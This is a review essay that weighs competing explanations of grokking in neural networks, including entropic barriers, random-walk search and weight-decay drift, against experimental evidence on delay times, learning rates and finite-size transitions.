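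Relaxation can be extremely slow without any energy barrier. *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* describes N particles in N boxes, where each empty box lowers the energy. At zero temperature, particles move freely between occupied boxes but cannot enter empty ones. No move raises the energy, but as boxes empty, the others become fuller and take far longer to empty by chance. The probability that random movement empties a given box is roughly e⁻², or 14 percent, with two particles per box, and about 1 in 22,000 with ten.

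The volume measurements show that generalising solutions are common, so their rarity cannot explain the delay. The measurements are weaker evidence against a barrier, because the map has only two coordinates, loss and test accuracy. Two networks at the same point on the map can be far apart in parameter space, and a ridge between them would not appear. The volumes also depend on the limits that Zhang and colleagues set for the parameters in each layer, and they do not account for weight decay.

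### Grokking as a reaction limited by entropy

Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, also starts from a connected region of parameter space with zero training loss, but treats movement within it as a random walk. During memorisation the network moves steadily downhill, so the distance it travels grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the zero-loss region, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the two distances are similar, the number of steps needed to generalise is about the square of the number needed to memorise. This matches the experiment by Power and colleagues, where memorising took roughly 10³ steps and generalising roughly 10⁶.

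That match is less impressive than it looks because the rule can hold at only one learning rate. In Langevin dynamics, which Kozyrev uses as the model, halving the learning rate doubles both times, to 2,000 and 2 million steps, but the square of 2,000 is 4 million. With batch noise, the rule could still hold at other learning rates. But batch noise shrinks as the loss falls, so it would be weakest after memorization, when noise is needed to move the network to the generalizing solution.

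Kozyrev's explanation of how the amount of data affects the delay is more useful. If each additional training example removes the same fraction of the zero-loss region, the entropy of the memorising region falls steadily as data are added, and its free energy rises. The Eyring equation then predicts that the delay shrinks exponentially, as Power and colleagues observed.

However, an entropy-limited reaction needs a narrow transition state, because a rate is slow only if the transition state has a higher free energy than the starting state. Kozyrev identifies the transition state with the neighbourhood of the generalising solution, but also describes that neighbourhood as a wide valley with high entropy. If the valley is wider than the starting region, nothing limits the rate. The volume map showed no narrow passage, although its two coordinates could hide one. *Generalization in Learning*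 (2026) applies the same equation to show that networks leave wide valleys more slowly than narrow ones. This would explain why a network stays at the generalising solution, but not why it takes so long to leave the memorising one.

### A drift that needs no noise

Weight decay can cause the delay without a barrier or a random search. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) analysed gradient descent with infinitely small steps and weak weight decay in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. The network first moves quickly to a set of points where the slope of the loss is zero. After a time of about 1/(weight decay), it begins to drift along this set towards smaller weights.

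*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has three weights and one training example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit the example. The weights (3, 0, 0) fit it, but for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 they give 3 instead of their sum, 6. Weight decay moves the model to (1, 1, 1), the shortest weight vector that fits the example, which adds any three numbers correctly.

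With learning rate and weight decay both set to 0.01, the error on the training example falls to 1 percent of its starting value in about 150 steps. The distance to (1, 1, 1) takes about 46,000 steps to fall by the same factor. The loss including weight decay is a single bowl, steep in one direction and almost flat in the other two, so the memorising weights lie on a gentle slope rather than in a separate minimum.

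If drift alone caused the delay, halving the learning rate should double it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this on addition modulo 97, with five seeds at each of five learning rates from 0.002 down to 0.0001. Each step halved the learning rate except the third, which cut it 2.5-fold, and the delay grew by factors of 2.1, 3.0, 6.8 and 2.8. Over the full twentyfold range, the delay grew about 120-fold, whereas drift predicts 20-fold and a random search 400-fold. A fixed barrier with a temperature proportional to the learning rate fits worse. It predicts that the last reduction lengthens the delay by the largest factor, because that reduction changes 1/η most, but the third reduction did.

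Drift towards smaller weights cannot be the only cause of grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives delayed generalisation without weight decay in a solvable model. Even when the model has nearly learned the right feature, leftover contributions from irrelevant features can keep its test accuracy low. Networks can also generalise with large weights. A network trained with WanD, an optimiser that Zhang and colleagues built from their sampling method, generalised after about 2,000 steps while the length of its weight vector grew to about 175.

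### The case for a barrier

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* attributes grokking to a barrier in the loss. The evidence comes from networks that Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started in a metastable state. Their linear networks could not memorise the noisy training data, yet their test error still fell after a delay. Ersoy and Wiesner take this as a sign that memorising is not essential to grokking, and suggest that the name may cover several mechanisms. But networks that grok on arithmetic start from random weights, and Ersoy and Wiesner's randomly started networks never entered the metastable state.

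*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested an Arrhenius-style law on 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53 with 40 percent of the pairs. Only 168 of them grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the learning coefficient λ before and after grokking, calculated the drop in free energy, and compared it with the logarithm of the delay. The hypothesis was that a larger drop means a longer delay. The slope had the predicted sign, but the fit explained little of the variation.

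An Arrhenius rate depends on the height of the barrier, not on the drop in free energy, and the experiment did not measure the height. Even a close fit would therefore not have been evidence of a barrier. Leaving out the 332 networks that never grokked may also have removed the longest delays. Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 polygon networks and called the result inconclusive, because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

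The effect of batch size gives some evidence against treating SGD's noise as a simple temperature. If the noise acted as a temperature proportional to η/B, the exponent that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fitted for memorisation should rise in proportion to the batch size B. Instead, it fell by 40 to 50 percent for each fourfold increase in B. This result concerns memorisation, so it doesn't rule out a barrier on the way to generalising.

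Other research does describe the plateau as a trap. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the loss became more sharply curved in directions perpendicular to the network's path during the plateau, and interpreted generalisation as escape from a metastable state. Rising curvature could create an entropic barrier like the one Di Carlo and colleagues found, but curvature would also rise for a network drifting along a narrowing valley.

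*Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) argues that the plateau is a stable equilibrium, and that to leave it a network needs the directed noise of adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step separately. That cannot be a general requirement, because Rubin and colleagues' networks reached the generalising phase with noise of equal strength in every direction.

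### Training without batch noise

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (August 2026), Chan, Zhang and colleagues tested the glass analogy on a one-layer transformer that learned x² + y modulo 67. They averaged results over 20 runs of 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Every step used the full training set, which eliminated batch noise. To see how sensitive the training path was, they added random noise to the parameters with a standard deviation of 0.00001, too little to change the training curves.

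With weight decay, the networks still generalised after about 3,000 epochs. This is strong evidence against a barrier that only noise could carry them across, although momentum could carry them over a low barrier. With the same optimiser, weight decay also shortened the delay, as the drift account predicts.

Chan and colleagues then measured how the networks moved:

| Measurement | During the plateau | Interpretation as a glass | Interpretation as a drift |
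|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in 20 epochs | Fell from about 1 to 0.01 in the first 100 epochs, and later to 0.0001 | Frozen motion | Small slope |
| Correlation between copies of one network | Stayed near 1 if the copies separated after epoch 100 | Ageing | All copies follow the same slope |
| Shape of the path | Almost straight | Confinement to a channel | Steady descent |

The measurements are consistent with the glass account, but a slow, nearly deterministic descent would also produce each of them. Distinguishing the two would require testing whether the network's slowness depends on its history as well as on the slope at its current position.

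Chan and colleagues also tried to speed up the change with a method that physicists use to equilibrate simulated glasses. Whenever the path became nearly straight, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of parameters within a layer, one pair for every hundred parameters. They undid a swap only if it raised the training loss above that of the untrained network. With these swaps, the networks generalised after about 650 epochs instead of 3,000. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 had a similar effect.

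Disturbing the network can therefore make it leave the plateau much sooner than normal. However, this would also be true if there were a barrier, since heating speeds up most reactions. The limit on the loss was so high that the swaps could undo much of the memorising, which makes them closer to a partial restart than to a small push. The speed-up fits a random search better than a pure drift, but it does not show that a random search causes the delay in an undisturbed network.

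### A sharp boundary with a time limit

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) asked whether grokking is a true phase transition or only a steep but smooth change. Physicists test this by enlarging the system, because a true transition sharpens as the system grows and a smooth change does not. Bi and colleagues used the prime p as the system size and the share of pairs in the training set as the control variable. For each network, they measured how strongly its internal signals concentrated in five directions.

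The main experiment covered 13 primes p from 53 to 251 and ten training shares, with 50 seeds per combination. The change became sharper as p grew. The curves of a statistic that compares seeds crossed near a training share of 0.39 for every p, as expected at a true transition. The differences between seeds also grew with p, and a standard comparison of fits favored continued growth over levelling off by about 300 to 1. In a second experiment, with six primes from 149 to 397 and finer steps in the training share, the ratio was about 4,400 to 1 and the crossing was near 0.42.

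It is unresolved whether the transition is first-order. At the two largest primes, the crossing statistic became strongly negative, which can happen when two phases coexist. But if a barrier separated two coexisting phases, runs with different seeds should have split into a memorising group and a generalising group, and they did not.

The boundary may also simply reflect the time limit, since every run stopped after at most 40,000 steps. Bi and colleagues averaged each network's state over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so a network still on its plateau counted as having settled there. If the delay grows exponentially as the training share shrinks, a fixed time limit produces a sharp boundary below which networks do not generalise in time. More training would move such a boundary, but slowly. Bi and colleagues consider a transition a more natural explanation than a general slowdown, but only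 longer runs could show whether the boundary stays in place.

### How long the networks waited

Whether a network appears able to generalise can depend on how long it is trained. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (September 2026), Opus and Lu trained four groups of 16 networks on addition modulo 113 for up to 40,000 epochs. No networks grokked with 25 percent of the pairs, 11 did with 30 percent, and all 16 did with 40 percent. The fourth group had random labels and could not generalise. The 11 networks in the 30 percent group grokked between epochs 28,861 and 37,838, so with a limit of 28,000 epochs that group would have appeared unable to generalise. Each percentage was tested with only one random choice of pairs, so the counts do not isolate the effect of the percentage itself.

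Opus and Lu tested whether independently trained networks become more varied after grokking, as a theory of disordered magnets might suggest. They matched the hidden units of each pair of networks and then compared the weights. The spread of the similarity scores rose about 5.6-fold, but their program had reordered the weights without the corresponding biases, which changed what the networks computed. They therefore reported the outcome as undetermined, and the rise is not evidence for a barrier or a glass.

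The times at which the networks grokked are evidence against a fixed barrier, meaning one that a network has the same chance of crossing at every epoch. With such a barrier, some networks should grok early. The best-fitting average wait for the 30 percent group would be about 52,000 epochs, and the chance that none of its 16 networks grokked before epoch 28,861 would be about 1 in 7,000. A drift would produce the long minimum wait that was observed, but so would a barrier that slowly shrinks as the weights decay. The result applies to one network design and one set of training pairs.

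### Is the memorising solution a kinetic product?

The memorising solution forms sooner than the generalising one, so in the broad sense of kinetic control it is the kinetic product of a short run. The generalising solution has lower measured complexity and takes up more of the parameter space, which makes it the better candidate for the stable product.

Starting a network near its final solution can remove almost all of the delay. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* reports that the median network generalised after 64,050 steps, but after only 150 if it started in the subspace (restricted set of directions) that the final solution uses. The closer a network started to this subspace, the shorter the delay. The better solution was available from the start, and the delay was the time needed to find it. Seeds of the stable form had a similar effect in the crystallisation of tolfenamic acid. The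 result does not show whether a ridge, a long search or a slow drift caused the delay, because starting in the final subspace avoids all three.

In chemistry, however, a kinetic product is a distinct substance at its own energy minimum, and it must cross a barrier to become anything else. No experiment has found such a barrier in the standard arithmetic tasks. Networks grok without batch noise, and the waiting times in the 30 percent group do not look like those of random crossings of a fixed barrier. In the three-weight example, the memorising solution is not even a local minimum once the loss includes weight decay, so it resembles a reaction stopped too early more than a finished product.

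When training includes weight decay, the evidence best supports slow drift as the main cause of the delay, though random movement can shorten it. The evidence for drift is weaker without weight decay, where a slow search through a flat region remains plausible. In ordinary grokking, calling the memorizing solution the "kinetic product" correctly implies that it appears first, but wrongly suggests that the network is trapped there.
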